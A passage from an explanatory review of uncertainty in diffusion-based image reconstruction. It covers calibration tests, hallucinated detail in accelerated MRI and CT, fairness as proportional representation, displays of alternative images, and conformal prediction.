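A rank test uses this idea. It calculates a single number, such as the brightness of one region, for the true image and for 99 samples. The rank is how many samples have a value below the true one, from 0 to 99, and over many test cases a calibrated sampler produces all 100 ranks equally often. *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026) explains how to read a histogram of the ranks. A U shape means that the samples vary too little, since the true value is often above or below most of them. A central hump means that they vary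 too much, and a lean to one side means that they are systematically too high or too low.

These tests can expose problems that accuracy scores miss. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) compared methods for filling in readings from dead areas of a particle detector. One diffusion method, DDRM, had competitive accuracy, but its stated ranges contained the true energy less often than they should have.

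A rank test uses a single number from each image, so it can miss errors in the rest of the image. A test called TARP compares whole images instead. For each measurement, the tester chooses a reference image and calculates the fraction of samples that are closer to it than the truth is. If the sampler is correct, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many measurements.

*Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sampler can ignore the measurement, draw random images from the prior, and still get a perfect test result if the tester chooses reference images without regard to the measurement. The true images also come from the prior, so over the whole test set they look like more of the sampler's samples.

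Even when the reference image depends on the measurement, errors can cancel and go undetected. Suppose two measurements are equally common, and a region that should contain the truth 50% of the time does so 70% of the time for the first and 30% for the second. The average is 50%. Another set of reference images might give 60% and 40%, which also averages to 50%. Remy and colleagues expose the error by using the first set of images for the first measurement and the other set for the second, which gives rates of 70% and 40% and an average of 55%.

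They prove that if the tests include reference images of every kind and enough ways of switching between sets, only the true posterior passes them all, though in practice they can try only some of the combinations. They also turned the test into a training penalty and tried it on three imaging problems, including MRI. It was the only penalty they compared that brought the samplers within the calibrated range on all three, according to a separate test, and it hardly changed the quality of single-image estimates.

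If testers draw the true images from the program's own prior, they check only whether the sampling works. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) instead uses real test data, which checks the prior, the measurement model and the sampler together.

### Separating what the measurement fixes from what it leaves free

Even a calibrated set of samples doesn't show why the samples differ. Some of the variation comes from noise in the measurement, and some from features that the instrument never records. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (Guo, Deng and Grover, 2026) measures the two sources separately for linear forward models.

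They call the part of an image that affects the measurement α and the null-space part β. Once α is known, the measurement gives no further information about β, so

p(α, β given y) = p(α given y) p(β given α).

The first factor covers doubt caused by noise. The second covers what they call intrinsic ambiguity, which would remain even with a noiseless measurement. The variance of β splits in a similar way:

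Var(β given y) = E[Var(β given α)] + Var(E[β given α]),

where the outer average and the outer variance run over the values of α that the measurement allows. The first term is the average intrinsic ambiguity, and the second is doubt about α that carries over to β.

Guo and colleagues illustrated this with MRI scans of knees that kept 25% of the spatial frequencies. As they added noise, the total variance of β rose while the intrinsic ambiguity stayed roughly constant. Repeating the same scan would reduce the variance due to noise, but reducing the rest would require recording other frequencies.

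They then applied the split to electroencephalography (EEG), which estimates activity inside the brain from electrodes on the scalp. Their simulation had 60 sensors and 4,699 possible sources. They built two systems that used the same diffusion model to estimate α. One filled in β with another diffusion model, and the other used a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older type of generator.

On 450 test cases, the two systems were almost equally accurate, with correlations between reconstructed and true activity of 0.698 for the diffusion model and 0.693 for the VAE. But a rank test on the overall strength of β showed that they erred in opposite directions. The diffusion model's samples were usually too strong, with the true strength ranking near the bottom, while the VAE's were usually too weak, with the true strength ranking near the top. The VAE's samples also barely varied anywhere in the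 brain, as if the scalp readings almost fully determined the activity.

The accuracy scores did not reflect this difference because Guo and colleagues calculated them from the average of 200 samples, which does not show how much the samples vary. Similarly, in the two-pixel example, a correct sampler and a program that always returned (0.7,0.3) would have the same average.

Maps of the variation were also an incomplete check. The diffusion model's map looked plausible, with more uncertainty about deep sources, which EEG detects poorly. Only the rank test showed that the model's samples were too strong. The experiment simulated activity in a model of one person's head, so it shows that methods with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration, but not how often this happens in practice.

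### How many samples are enough

Even a perfect sampler can miss an alternative by chance. If an alternative has probability p and the samples are independent, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. Five samples therefore miss a 30% alternative with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. For a 95% chance of seeing the alternative at least once, k must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

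| Probability of the alternative | Chance that five samples all miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Estimating an alternative's probability takes more samples than seeing it once. Estimating a 30% probability to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes around 320 samples. A handful of reconstructions can show that the answer is in doubt, but can't give reliable odds or rule out a rare alternative. Showing a person all 59 or 299 images is rarely practical, so a display has to summarise them.

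The table also assumes that the sampler uses the right probabilities. If it returns a 5% alternative only 1% of the time, the chance that 59 samples all miss it is 55% instead of 5%. If it never returns the alternative, more samples won't reveal it.

The average success rate over many images also overstates how much repeated runs help on a hard image. DAPS was correct in 38.5% of its ImageNet runs. If every image had the same 38.5% chance of success, all four runs would fail on about 14% of images. In fact, all four failed on 25%, probably because some images were much harder than others.

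### Fairness without naming groups

The frequencies of the samples also determine which groups of people appear in them. Jalal and colleagues propose a fairness condition called conditional proportional representation. For every group c and every measurement y,

P(reconstruction is in c given y) = P(true image is in c given y).

If 30% of the people a blurred photograph could show belong to a group, 30% of the reconstructions should show someone from that group.

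Posterior sampling meets the condition by definition because, given the measurement, the reconstruction and the true image have the same distribution. They are therefore equally likely to belong to any given group, including one nobody has specified. Conversely, a method that matches the posterior probability of every possible group must match the whole posterior, so Jalal and colleagues conclude that posterior sampling is the only method that meets the condition without a list of groups.

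This matters because people disagree about where to draw the lines between racial groups. An alternative is to require equal accuracy, so that members of every group have the same chance of a reconstruction that shows their own group, but whether a program meets this requirement depends on the grouping. If a program reconstructs a South Asian face as East Asian, that is an error when the two groups are separate and a success when both count as Asian. Merging the groups therefore raises measured accuracy for Asian faces but not for white faces. Jalal and colleagues prove that no program can equalise accuracy under both groupings if the measurements can't fully separate South Asian from East Asian faces.

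Their own condition makes the number of errors equal in each direction, but the error rate can still depend on the true scene. In the two-pixel example, the truth is (1,0) and the sample is (0,1) in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, and the reverse happens equally often. The sample is therefore wrong for 30% of the scenes that are really (1,0) and 70% of those that are really (0,1).

The same thing happened in their cat-and-dog experiment. Given 8-by-8-pixel pictures, posterior sampling turned 70 of 125 cats into dogs and 59 of 500 dogs into cats, error rates of 56% and 12%. With two groups, giving each equal weight in the prior would equalise the rates, but the developers would have to name the groups. The condition also doesn't cover image quality, so a program could meet it while producing worse pictures of a minority.

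Finally, the guarantee holds only if the prior matches the people or animals in the photographs. Suppose half of the animals are cats, and a certain blurred picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The correct probability of a cat is two-thirds. With a prior of 20% cats, the sampler calculates

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1/3.

It would show cats half as often as it should, and drawing more samples wouldn't correct the error. The unbalanced cat-and-dog experiments couldn't detect this kind of bias because Jalal and colleagues gave each test set the same mix of animals as the generator's training data.

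## Invented and missing detail in medical images

When a hospital shortens a scan or lowers the dose, the scanner records too little data to determine a single image. Reconstruction software uses a prior to fill in the missing detail, and the detail it adds can hide disease or look like it.

A 4-fold accelerated MRI scan records only a quarter of the usual lines of spatial frequencies. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* that long scans are uncomfortable and give patients more time to move, which blurs the picture.

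Computed tomography (CT) builds a cross-section of the body from X-ray views at many angles. A weaker beam reduces the radiation but makes each reading noisier, and taking fewer views leaves gaps between the angles. Super-resolution software takes a coarse scan and adds fine detail that the scanner never recorded.

### How a prior can hide or invent a lesion

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a small lesion, and a fast scan carries no information about whether it is present. A prior learned from representative scans gives the lesion a probability of 2%. A program that returns the most probable image shows healthy tissue for everyone and misses all 20 lesions. A program that samples one image per patient from the posterior shows a lesion in about 20 patients, regardless of who has one. On average, 0.4 of those patients have a lesion and 19.6 do not.

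Both programs use the correct prior, but a real training set may be less representative. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) note in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that even a large dataset may lack rare abnormalities. If the prior rules out a lesion, posterior samples never show it, just as they never show grey in the two-pixel example.

Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to whoever uses the image. Radiologists recognise the streaks that a conventional CT method leaves when views are missing, but may take a false blood vessel for a real one. A system that makes fewer errors can therefore do more harm. For example, if radiologists spot nine of a conventional method's ten serious errors but only one of a neural network's four, they miss one error from the conventional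 method and three from the network.

### Why accuracy and stability conflict

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves that no reconstruction method can avoid such errors in every situation. "Kernel" is another name for the null space.

Let A be a linear forward model, and let d be a detail, such as a lesion, that is large in the image but nearly invisible in the measurement, so that the size of A(d) is at most a small number δ. Suppose a program reconstructs the image x + d with an error of at most δ. Suppose also that the program is stable, meaning that a change in the measurement changes the output by at most L times as much.

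The program now receives a measurement of x, which lacks the detail, with noise of size at most δ. This measurement differs from that of x + d by at most 2δ, half from the noise and half from the missing detail. The output therefore differs from the earlier one by at most 2Lδ. Since the earlier output was within δ of x + d, the new one is within

(1 + 2L)δ

of x + d. If δ is 0.01 and L is 5, this distance is at most 0.11. A lesion of size 1 then appears almost in full in the scan of a patient who doesn't have it.

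A program that reconstructs both x and x + d accurately must be unstable. If each error is at most 0.01, the two outputs must differ by at least 0.98, while the measurements differ by at most 0.01. The program must magnify this change in the measurement at least 98 times, so noise too small to notice could make the lesion appear or disappear. If the detail lies exactly in the null space, the two measurements are identical, and a program with one output per measurement must get at least one patient wrong.

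Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated 5-fold accelerated MRI. They trained a network to reconstruct a brain image to which they had added two artificial details. One, a Mickey Mouse figure, lay in the null space, and the other had a large effect on the measurement. When they gave the network the same brain without either detail, it added the Mickey Mouse figure but not the other detail.

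The conflict arises only if the possible images include two that differ by a nearly invisible detail. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that networks free of hallucinations exist for suitable classes of images, if the developers know the class. But a finite training set doesn't identify the class, and any method that is accurate on such a set hallucinates with high probability on infinitely many larger classes. The theorems cover older methods as well as neural networks, but they don't predict how often errors occur on a real scanner.

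Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, calculate how large an error could be. For a given measurement, they find the plausible images that fit it and estimate the greatest distance between any two. The true image is one of them, so a program that returns one of these images can't be further from the truth than this distance. In the two-pixel example, the distance between (1,0) and (0,1) is √2, or about 1.41. The calculation requires a collection of plausible images, but not the patient's true image. If a rare lesion is missing from the collection, the limit doesn't account for it.

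### False details in the fastMRI challenge

Leading methods made such errors in a public contest in reconstructing brain scans, described in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020). The organisers deleted lines from full scans to simulate 4-fold and 8-fold acceleration. They gave the teams 6,405 scans for training and validation and kept back the full versions of another 894. A third track tested 4-fold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers outside the training data.

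Eight groups made 19 submissions. The organisers chose three finalists in each track by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then compared the finalists' images with the full scans in 18 cases.

Some reconstructions contained false blood vessels, and one had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Others turned an abnormality into what looked like normal anatomy, such as a vessel or a fold in the brain's surface. The published examples come from three of the five finalist teams, and all had high SSIM scores.

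A small false structure barely affects a score averaged over the whole image. Even if it lowered the local score from 1 to 0 at 200 positions in an image of 320 by 320 pixels, the average would fall by only 200/102,400, or about 0.002. That is less than half the 0.005 gap between the first and third teams in the 4-fold track.

SSIM was a better guide to overall quality. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM got the radiologists' best rating. The radiologists often saw little difference between the 4-fold images, but several said that none of the 8-fold images would be acceptable. Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic way to detect hallucinations and didn't count them, so the contest shows that leading methods produced them but not how often.

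### Image quality and cancer detection in prostate MRI

*Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better-looking images also help to find disease. The researchers used scans of 1,535 patients from three Dutch hospitals, reserving 306 for testing. They simulated scans accelerated 4-fold and 8-fold and trained a network to restore the images.

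Reader studies large enough to catch uncommon errors take a lot of radiologists' time, so a second network looked for likely cancers. The outlines that radiologists had already drawn around suspicious areas served as the correct answers. The detection score, where higher is better, is the area under a curve that plots the share of lesions found against false alarms per patient, between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms.

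| Scan | Reconstruction | SSIM | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Standard | Reference image | 1.58 |
| 4-fold | Plain, without a network | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| 4-fold | Network | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| 8-fold | Plain, without a network | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 8-fold | Network | 0.67 | 1.12 |

The network clearly improved SSIM, but detection remained much worse than on full scans. At 4-fold acceleration, the detector still found 84% of the patients with suspicious lesions, but the share of patients without such lesions that it wrongly flagged rose from 25% to 46%.

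SSIM was higher than with the plain reconstruction, but detection was worse than with the full scan. The network's detection scores were slightly higher than those for the plain reconstruction, though the differences could be due to chance. The main finding is that the network made the images look better without restoring the diagnostic information that the faster scan had lost. Some reconstructions also contained hallucinations. One led the detector to report a lesion that it didn't find in the full scan, and another hid a lesion.

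Part of the decline may come from the detector, which had been trained only on full scans. Van Lohuizen and colleagues chose not to retrain it because retraining could have taught it to overlook false details. But a detector may fail on an unfamiliar-looking image that a radiologist would read correctly.

They checked this with one radiologist and 30 cases, half with the largest changes in the detector's output and half with the smallest. The radiologist compared each full scan with its accelerated version and judged whether the two were consistent. Agreement with the detector, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.2 at 4-fold and 0.4 at 8-fold acceleration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The 95% confidence interval at 4-fold was about −0.1 to 0.5, so the check is weak evidence that the detector reacted to the same changes as a radiologist would.

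### Hallucination maps

An ordinary error map subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, which mixes errors due to the prior with those due to noise or a faulty forward model. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, separate them for linear forward models:

1. They work out which patterns in an image the scanner can record reliably. Patterns so faint in the measurement that noise would swamp them count as part of the null space.
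2. They estimate the recordable part of the image from the measurement without a prior, and subtract it from the same part of the reconstruction. The result is the measurement-space map, which needs no true image.
3. They take the null-space part of the reconstruction and subtract the null-space part of the true image. The result is the null-space map, which shows errors due to the prior.
4. To pick out structures that might mislead a reader, they smooth the null-space map, keep the strongest 5% of values and discard patches smaller than 100 pixels.

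Suppose the true image in the two-pixel example is (0,1) and a program returns (1,0). Both images have the same recordable part, (0.5,0.5), so the measurement-space map is blank. The null-space part is (0.5,−0.5) for the reconstruction and (−0.5,0.5) for the truth. The null-space map is the difference between them, (1,−1). It shows the error but, unlike the measurement-space map, can't be computed without the true image.

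Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated 3-fold accelerated MRI. They trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with two methods that use no training images. On new adult scans, the network recovered fine structures that the other two smoothed away. On children's scans from an epilepsy study, it added false structures and lost its advantage. Its typical SSIM in the flagged regions was lower than that of one of the other two methods. The children's scans also came from different scanners, so age may not be the only cause.

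The calculation requires an accurate forward model, which outside developers may not have, and it can be too demanding for large scans. There is also no general rule for choosing the cut-offs in step 4.

### Comparing small patches by spatial frequency

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developed a method at the FDA that doesn't require the forward model. Its name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation. It compares a reconstruction with a reference image, which a conventional method produces from a full scan of the same patient:

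1. The program takes a small patch from the same place in both images. For CT super-resolution, the patches were 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It splits each patch into spatial frequencies and groups them into rings, from coarse patterns to fine ones.
3. It calculates how well the two patches match in each ring:

 correlation = Σ F₁F₂\* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²),

 where F₁ and F₂ are the frequency components of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums cover one ring.
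4. It finds the frequency at which the correlation drops below a set level, 0.5 for CT.
5. It flags the patch if this drop comes at or below a cut-off frequency, which the developers choose using known hallucinations.
6. It repeats the comparison across the whole image.

In the CT test, the low-resolution input kept roughly the lowest quarter of the frequencies, and the cut-off was at about a third of the highest frequency. A patch would be flagged if its correlation fell below 0.5 before the cut-off, for example at 30% of the highest frequency. The patches need to be small because correctly restored tissue in a larger area can outweigh a local error.

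Kc and colleagues applied the method to SRGAN, a super-resolution network they had trained on CT scans from six patients. In one image, SRGAN turned a single loop of bowel into two. It also added structures that looked like plaque and showed some fat as air. The last error could seriously mislead radiologists, who learn to look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

The plaque-like errors are weaker evidence for the detection method, because Kc and colleagues had used examples of them to set the cut-off. The method also detected fat shown as air, which was not among those examples, so it can find new kinds of error. However, the tuning images and all 188 test images came from the same patient.

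They tested two versions of this patient's scan, a smooth one similar to SRGAN's training data and a sharper one.

| Method | SSIM, smooth | Patches flagged, smooth | SSIM, sharp | Patches flagged, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smooth enlargement | 0.904 | 36.8% | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | 0.945 | 3.7% | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN, a more advanced network | 0.970 | 4.2% | 0.878 | 7.5% |

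SR-WGAN had a better SSIM than SRGAN but more flagged patches, although Kc and colleagues say false alarms could explain the increase. Ordinary enlargement had by far the most flagged patches, even though it invents no anatomy. The percentage of flagged patches therefore measures lost detail as well as false detail.

The problem also occurs without neural networks. On four children's brain scans with 3-fold acceleration, the method flagged 21.9% of patches from a network and 21.4% from a conventional technique that favours images with few abrupt changes in brightness.

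The result also depends on the cut-off and patch size, so an image with no flagged regions may still contain hallucinations. For a CT image made from only 36 views, the first setting flagged nothing. A stricter cut-off and smaller patches flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed errors including distorted bowel and missing boundaries between muscles.

Both the null-space map and sFRC need a full scan of the same patient, and a hospital that already has one doesn't need the fast reconstruction. So the two methods are useful for testing software before hospitals adopt it, but they can't be used to check a new patient's fast scan. The measurement-space map doesn't need a full scan, but it can't show false details in the null space. Posterior samples don't need one either, but they can mislead if the prior is wrong.

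### Performance in routine use

Deep-learning reconstruction also has a good record at moderate acceleration. Muckley and colleagues cite an earlier validation in which radiologists could use 4-fold accelerated knee scans interchangeably with ordinary ones. They put the limit for methods of this kind between 4-fold and 8-fold. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (Lyo, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports those benefits across routine neuroradiology examinations. *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI* (Gotta, Ait Bachir and colleagues, 2025), a prospective study, reports faster scans and better images.

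These results don't contradict the prostate study, because the amount of detail the prior must supply can differ even at the same acceleration factor. Many scanners record with several receiver coils at once. Each coil picks up the body's signal differently, and software can use those differences to recover part of what the skipped lines would have shown. The prostate study started from finished images and had no separate coil data. Its network also cleaned up images without checking them against the recorded frequencies, whereas the leading fastMRI entries checked repeatedly.

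Reconstructed images can have good overall quality and still frequently contain new errors. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical evaluation of Deep ResolveBoost, a commercial reconstruction program. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. The evaluation counted any new flaw in the image as an artefact, so this figure isn't a hallucination rate. In two patients, however, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions there.

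Small reader studies can easily miss uncommon errors. In *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025), Sim, Yap and colleagues gave 49 people both a standard and an accelerated shoulder scan, and two radiologists rated the images without knowing which was which. This design is good for comparing typical quality, but if a serious error affected 1% of patients, there would be a 61% chance (0.99⁴⁹) that a group of 49 included no case of it. Employees of AIRS Medical, which develops reconstruction software, co-wrote this study, and employees of the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers co-wrote the abdominal study.

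Kc and colleagues say that FDA authorisations of AI software for reconstructing or processing images have risen by about 25% a year since 2018. They also find that the established tests are poorly suited to detecting hallucinations. Scores such as SSIM average over the whole image, and scans of test objects with discs, wires or bars don't show how a network behaves on scans of patients. Reader studies measure performance on a chosen task, such as finding one type of lesion, but hallucinations can take unexpected forms.

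Granstedt and colleagues recommend testing AI reconstructions on several tasks, such as detecting and classifying disease, using standard sets of scans with diagnoses confirmed by patient follow-up. Their paper and the one on sFRC are research by FDA staff and do not set requirements for manufacturers.

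## Displaying a range of possible images

The most common way to show how much a set of samples varies is an uncertainty map, an image of the standard deviation of each pixel's brightness across the samples. It is usually displayed beside a reconstruction. Yesilyurt and Oktem, for example, made a map from six Dual Flow samples of a face with a square missing from the middle. The map had high values around an eyebrow, where the samples differed.

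In the two-pixel example, each pixel has one brightness in 70% of samples and the opposite brightness in the other 30%. Each pixel's standard deviation is therefore √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46, so the standard deviation map gives both pixels the same value. It doesn't show that one pixel is white exactly when the other is black. A viewer who also sees the posterior mean, (0.7, 0.3), and treats the pixels as independent would give (1,1) and (0,0) a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% each, a total of 42% for images that the measurement rules out.

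Nehme, Yair and Michaeli (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components*, describe the same problem at the edge of an object. When a program greatly enlarges an image, it may not be able to determine exactly where the edge lies. The map then shows a band of uncertain pixels, although the uncertainty is about whether the whole edge sits a little to the left or right. Belhasin, Romano and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems*, add that separate ranges for each pixel exaggerate the uncertainty. In the two-pixel example, a range of 0 to 1 for each pixel allows every brightness pair in a square, but the consistent pairs all lie on one diagonal.

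A map can still show a viewer where to look. To show what might be there, a display has to keep each alternative whole.

### Galleries of samples

The simplest such display is a gallery of posterior samples. Each picture is a complete candidate, so pixels that vary together stay together.

However, most of the pictures may look alike. Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023), in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, give the example of a photograph with a missing patch of sky. Nearly every sample fills the patch with sky and cloud, though it could have contained a bird or a balloon. They also blanked out the eyes in a photograph of a face. None of the first ten samples had glasses, but 2 out of 100 did. At that rate, a gallery of five would include glasses about 10% of the time.

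They therefore tried choosing five pictures that differ in meaningful ways:

1. The program draws 100 samples.
2. A network trained to recognise attributes such as smiles and glasses converts each face into a list of numbers.
3. The program picks one sample at random, which will usually be a typical one.
4. It adds the sample whose numbers are furthest from those of the pictures already chosen, and repeats this until it has five.

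Online workers judged these sets more diverse than random sets of five. In a second test, the workers saw another sampled picture and said whether the set contained a very similar one. They said yes about 60% of the time for both kinds of set, so the selected sets covered the likely images about as well as the random ones. Neither test measured how probable the workers thought each picture was.

This display doesn't show how probable each image is. A face with glasses takes up one of the five places even if its probability is 2%. In the two-pixel example, a pair chosen this way would show (1,0) and (0,1) once each, which looks like an even split. Choosing the most distant samples also favours outliers, including any caused by an error in the sampler.

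Drawing 100 samples to show five is slow, so Cohen, Bahat and their co-authors also changed the diffusion process. The new version generates five pictures together and pushes apart any that are too similar. Workers judged the results more diverse than ordinary samples about 70% of the time for super-resolution and 60% for filling in missing parts, with no clear loss of quality.

### Main directions of variation

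Another display starts from the posterior mean and shows the main ways the true image might differ from it, called principal components. The first is the pattern of brightness changes that accounts for the most variation among the possible images, the second accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The viewer sees the mean image and a series of versions with more or less of one pattern added.

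In the two-pixel example, the first component is a multiple of (1,−1) and accounts for all the variation. It correctly shows that one pixel gets brighter as the other gets darker. But moving one standard deviation from the mean gives (1.16,−0.16) in one direction and (0.24,0.76) in the other. The first image has one pixel brighter than white and one darker than black, and the second has two grey pixels, which the prior excludes.

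Calculating the components from diffusion samples is slow, so Nehme, Yair and Michaeli trained a network to predict them directly. The training set has only one true image for each measurement, which isn't enough to show how the posterior varies. The network therefore learns from the errors of the mean across many similar measurements. Training makes the predicted components line up with those errors as closely as possible, and a further calculation keeps the components perpendicular to each other.

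The resulting patterns can be easy to interpret. For a very noisy image of a handwritten digit, the pictures changed from a 4 to a 9. Some nuclei appeared and disappeared in microscope images where the network had to predict the positions of cell nuclei, which would matter to a biologist counting cells.

However, a few components may cover very little of the uncertainty. On noisy photographs of faces enlarged 8-fold, the first five components accounted for only about 2% of the squared error, compared with about 29% when the task was to fill in a missing mouth. The network's components were also nearly perpendicular to those calculated from diffusion samples, even though both sets accounted for similar amounts of error. Nehme and his co-authors think this happens because many components have almost the same variance. The five that a viewer sees are then partly arbitrary.

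In *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, Manor and Michaeli (2023) obtain the components from an existing noise-removal network and estimate how probability is distributed along each one. For the two-pixel example, an exact graph of this distribution would have two spikes, at (1,0) and (0,1), and nothing in between. Users can also view the components for a single region of their choice.

### Trees of alternatives

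A tree shows the alternatives and their probabilities. In *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees*, Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024) put the posterior mean at the root and divide the possible images into groups. Each branch shows one group's average image and its probability, and can be divided again. In the two-pixel example, the root is (0.7, 0.3) and its branches are (1, 0), with a probability of 70%, and (0, 1), with a probability of 30%.

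Their network predicts only the images and probabilities at the ends of the branches. The program works back towards the root by adding the probabilities and taking weighted averages of the images. During training, it compares the true image with the first set of branches, adjusts mainly the closest one, and then repeats the comparison within that branch.

When the top 70% of a handwritten digit was missing, the first branches separated 7s from 9s, and later branches showed different ways of writing each. A viewer who wants to know whether the digit could be a 9 can follow the branch for 9s and ignore the rest.

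The researchers used 100 photographs of faces to compare their trees with ones made by grouping 100 samples from existing programs. Accuracy was similar, and the network took about 7 milliseconds to produce a whole tree. The probabilities that the trees gave to their branches were less impressive. They were scored by −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the branch closest to the true image, so lower is better. Giving each of three branches a probability of one-third would score ln(3), or 1.10. The trees averaged 0.9 for adding colour and for filling in missing mouths, but 1.3 for filling in missing eyes, which is worse than equal probabilities would score.

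Except in very simple cases, each branch is still an average, so pictures near the root are blurred and may not look like any possible image. Developers have to choose the number of branches and levels before training, and they have no general rule for doing so.

### Steering among consistent images

In the displays described so far, the program selects which alternatives to show. Explorable super-resolution instead lets the user ask for a particular kind of detail, which the program tries to produce without contradicting the measurement.

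Bahat and Michaeli (2019), in *Explorable Super Resolution*, introduced this approach with an editing program. Users can scribble on the image, copy a texture from elsewhere or try to imprint a shape. A final step then makes the result consistent. For a draft image x′, a measurement y and a linear forward model A, it returns

x = A⁺y + (x′ − A⁺Ax′),

where A⁺y is the part of the image that the measurement fixes and the bracket is the null-space part of the draft. Suppose a user of the two-pixel example draws (0.9,0.3), which averages 0.6 instead of the recorded 0.5. The program keeps the difference between the pixels and corrects the average, giving (0.8,0.2). This step can't increase the squared error if the forward model is right and the measurement has no noise, because the true image has the same measured part.

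One of their examples is a blurred photograph of a person whose shirt looks plain grey. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Tools Making Images Look Better*, the program could give the shirt black and white vertical stripes, horizontal stripes or checks, all of which become the same grey when the image is shrunk again.

Another example is a blurred licence plate. The true middle digit was a 1, but ESRGAN, a widely used super-resolution network, returned what looked like a 0. Bahat and Michaeli tried to imprint each digit from 0 to 9 in that position. The results for 0, 1 and 8 had only minor flaws, so they judged those three digits about equally likely. An investigator using ESRGAN alone would probably have searched for the wrong car.

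But the program doesn't calculate these likelihoods. The user judges them by how natural each result looks, which depends on the network as well as the evidence. A network better at drawing digits might produce a clean 6 too. The same concern applies to their medical example, a low-resolution X-ray of a shoulder. A gap of less than 7 millimetres between two bones is typical of a torn tendon. When they tried to imprint a narrower gap, the image developed flaws, so they inferred that a tear was unlikely. The flaws could also mean that the network was poor at drawing that anatomy.

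In *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution*, Gandikota and Chandramouli (2024) replaced the editing tools with written descriptions. They combined text-to-image diffusion models with several methods for keeping the output consistent with the input, and checked each output by shrinking it and comparing it with the input. In their main tests, the typical difference was less than about 0.6% of the brightness range.

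Following a text prompt can conflict with matching the measurement. The supplement to *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution* reports a test with the prompt "a photograph of a woman with curly hair". Making the model follow the prompt more closely increased the typical difference from the input from about 0.9% to 1.5% of the brightness range, although a step size also changed. Methods that replace the measured part directly, such as Bahat and Michaeli's, largely avoid this problem.

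The supplement also shows faces that the program produced from pictures of only 8 by 8 pixels. Depending on the prompt, the people differed in age and gender and did or didn't wear glasses. Getting the requested face therefore shows only that the face is possible. A detective who typed in a suspect's description might get a convincing match from a photograph of someone else. Users also won't see alternatives they don't think to request.

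### Conformal prediction

The probabilities in a gallery or tree are only as reliable as the program that produced them. Conformal prediction corrects a program's ranges by checking them against past cases with known answers.

Suppose a program estimates the volume of fat in a fast CT scan as a range, and a hospital has nine earlier patients with both a fast scan and a full one:

1. For each of the nine, the hospital calculates how far the true volume lies outside the program's range. If it lies inside, the figure is negative.
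2. It takes the largest of the nine figures, say 4 millilitres.
3. For a new patient, it extends the program's range by 4 millilitres at each end, so 50 to 60 becomes 46 to 64.

If the new patient is comparable to the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest figure. The new patient's true volume falls outside the extended range only if their figure is the largest, which has a probability of at most 1 in 10. The range therefore contains the true volume at least 90% of the time. With 99 earlier patients, the hospital could use the 90th smallest figure instead, so a few very bad cases would affect the range less.

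The argument requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner or a different group of patients can break this condition. The argument doesn't assume that the program's prior is right or that its samples have the correct frequencies, but a poor program gets wider ranges.

The guarantee holds on average over cases like those used for calibration, not for each patient. Suppose the ranges contain the truth for 95% of common cases but only 45% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the total. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee, yet a patient of the unusual kind has a 55% chance of getting a range that misses the truth.

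### Ranges for a clinical quantity

Many researchers have applied conformal prediction to the brightness of each pixel, which has the same problems as the uncertainty map. Belhasin and colleagues apply it to principal components instead and report much tighter ranges than pixel-by-pixel methods give.

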